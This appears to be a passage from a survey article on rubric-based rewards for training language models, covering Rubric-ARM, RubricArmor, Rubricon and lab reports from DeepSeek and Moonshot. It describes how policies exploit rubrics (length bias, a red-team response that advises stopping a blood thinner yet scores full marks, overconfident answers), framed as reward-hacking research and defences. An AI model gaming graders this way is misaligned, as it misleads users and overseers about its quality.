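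That specialisation hurts performance on other tasks. In Li and colleagues' comparison, DR Tulu scored 74.3 on ResearchQA, close to GPT-5's 77.6, but only 30.1 on IFEval, where Qwen3-4B, a model half its size, scored 80.6. DR Tulu's criteria did not reward following unrelated instructions about format.

### Training the writer and the judge in turn

Xu and colleagues train the criteria writer along with the judge. Their system, Rubric-ARM, starts from the *OpenRubrics* data and two copies of Qwen3-8B, one as writer and one as judge, and alternates between them, training one while the other is frozen. The judge is rewarded for matching the preference label and for addressing every criterion in the required format. The writer receives a reward of 1 if its rubric leads the judge to pick the labelled winner and 0 otherwise.

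The main ablation reversed the order of training. Training the judge first gave an average accuracy of 74.8 per cent over ten tests, and training the writer first gave 72.4. This makes sense because a poor judge can reach the wrong verdict even with a good rubric, and the writer then loses its reward. But 1.75 of the 2.4 points came from a single test of precise instruction-following, so the benefit is less general than it appears from the average. Xu and colleagues also prove that the writer's training signal is noisier early on, though the proof assumes that the writer's gradients are large enough compared with the judge's.

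The trained judge was useful for training policies. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 41.0 across Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, scored with and without corrections for style or length. DPO raised this to 47.9 with labels from the Skywork reward model, 48.6 with the *OpenRubrics* judge and 51.7 with Rubric-ARM. Further rounds with fresh responses raised it to 53.4.

The preference labels, many of which came from other models, are still the only source of outside information, and the model that writes the criteria is rewarded only for agreement with them. If longer responses usually win in the data, a criterion such as "covers the topic comprehensively" will earn reward even when a patient wanted a short answer. Training the writer and judge together could make such a bias harder to notice, because the rubric makes it look reasonable.

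Rubric-ARM's rubric writer averaged 68.5 per cent in Yang and colleagues' test, below the 70.1 for naive rubrics. It did well on difficult chat but lost nearly 16 points on safety. The test didn't evaluate the whole system, because it paired the writer with GPT-4.1-mini instead of Rubric-ARM's own trained judge. A newer model also wrote the naive rubrics. The results still suggest that the writer had adapted to particular kinds of data.

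### Attacking the rubric before training

Changing criteria during training deals with faults after the policy has begun to produce them. RubricArmor, the method in Yang and colleagues' October 2026 paper, looks for those faults in advance. A language model prompted to act as an attacker writes a response that meets every criterion but has a serious flaw. One model checks that the response earns full marks, and a quality judge confirms that the flaw is present and serious. A repair step then revises the rubric until the response loses marks, and a reviewer checks that the other criteria still work. The cycle runs at most seven times per prompt.

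For the atrial fibrillation rubric, the attacker could mention stroke, list the emergency symptoms, use plain language and then tell the patient to stop her blood thinner. The repair step would add a criterion against that advice. In a published example, a response that names Paris as France's capital but puts the city in Asia gets full marks under the original rubric.

Writing an actual bad response turned out to be important:

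| Method | Average accuracy on nine sets, per cent |
|---|---|
| Naive rubric | 70.1 |
| List possible flaws, without writing a response | 71.7 |
| Write a response that passes, without planting a flaw | 72.8 |
| Write a flawed response that passes, and confirm the flaw | 77.1 |

Asking a model to criticise its own rubric helped little. A confirmed example helped much more, probably because a model can recognise a fault in a finished response more easily than it can foresee one. The improvement did not come from longer rubrics, since the average number of criteria on JudgeBench rose only from 4.36 to 4.66.

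Training gains were smaller. Yang and colleagues trained three policies on 2,000 prompts, and RubricArmor gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures. On BiGGen Bench, it beat the strongest alternative by 0.4 to 0.8 points. It also led on every measure that corrects for length or style, so its advantage doesn't come from longer answers.

The method uses almost no outside information. One model plays the attacker, the quality judge, the repairer and the reviewer, while another checks whether a response meets the criteria. The method can bring out knowledge the model left out of its first rubric. But if the model wrongly treats stopping the blood thinner as safe, nothing prompts the attacker to plant that error, and the judge won't confirm it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the quality judge's mistakes can end up in the rubric.

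*Rubricon*, also from October 2026, combines this idea with RRD's comparison of strong and weak models. Its pipeline writes five rubrics and measures each criterion's

edge = pass rate of strong-model responses − pass rate of weak-model responses

If 80 per cent of the strong model's responses mention stroke and 30 per cent of the weak model's do, the edge is 0.5. The pipeline keeps the rubric with the highest average edge, adds missing criteria from the others and checks that the result covers every request in the prompt. It then writes some deliberately poor test responses and some meant to meet every criterion, and checks them for faults or omissions that the rubric misses. Finally, it removes criteria that have an edge below −0.10 or that an evasive answer could satisfy.

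The researchers tested the generated rubrics by ranking responses from eight models, some newer than the model that generated them, with both these and expert rubrics. The average correlation between the two rankings was a modest 0.428 for Rubricon and 0.393 for RRD. In Rubricon's first round, borrowing criteria and checking coverage left the correlation at about 0.36. The deliberately poor responses raised it most, from 0.362 to 0.388, which fits RubricArmor's result. On *RubricBench*'s human preferences, Rubricon scored 59.8 per cent and a coding agent free to write the rubric in any way scored 59.3, a negligible difference.

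The training comparison between Rubricon and RRD is stronger now that more than one judge has scored it. Rubricon's policy scored about three percentage points higher on the physicians' HealthBench criteria, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly two to four points. The lead remained when GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 5 scored the same responses. On HealthBench, both methods also had example answers from human experts, so the models didn't produce the rubrics entirely on their own.

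Those expert answers did not score highly on HealthBench's expert rubrics. Physicians may list more in a rubric than they would include in a reply to a patient, which would help explain why training on such rubrics produces long answers.

*Rubricon* recommends that experts always review generated rubrics. Its authors work at Handshake, which sells expert labour, but their results support the advice. A reviewer who deletes 20 of the 30 criteria for the short sales email would add information that none of the models supplied, in far less time than it takes to write a rubric from scratch.

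### What do the laboratories do?

Large developers have reported using rubric rewards, usually alongside other signals. In 2025, DeepSeek reported that it trained DeepSeek-V3.2 using a reward model with a separate rubric for each prompt on general tasks, and rule-based rewards on reasoning tasks.

Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, gave more detail in its 2025 report on Kimi K2. The model judges its own responses by comparing them in pairs, which is close to the closed loop described above. But people at Moonshot supplied criteria to express the model's general values, to discourage reward hacking, and to judge particular tasks. Moonshot also kept training the judge on tasks with verifiable rewards, hoping that accuracy there would carry over to subjective requests. Its 2026 report on Kimi K2.5 describes using several alternative rubrics so that the policy can't adapt to just one.

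These accounts are too brief to show how much the rubrics contributed, but they do show that Moonshot relied on human criteria and mechanical checks to anchor a judge that was otherwise grading itself. But Moonshot acknowledged that K2's criteria could favour confident answers even to ambiguous questions, because they discouraged the model from qualifying what it said.
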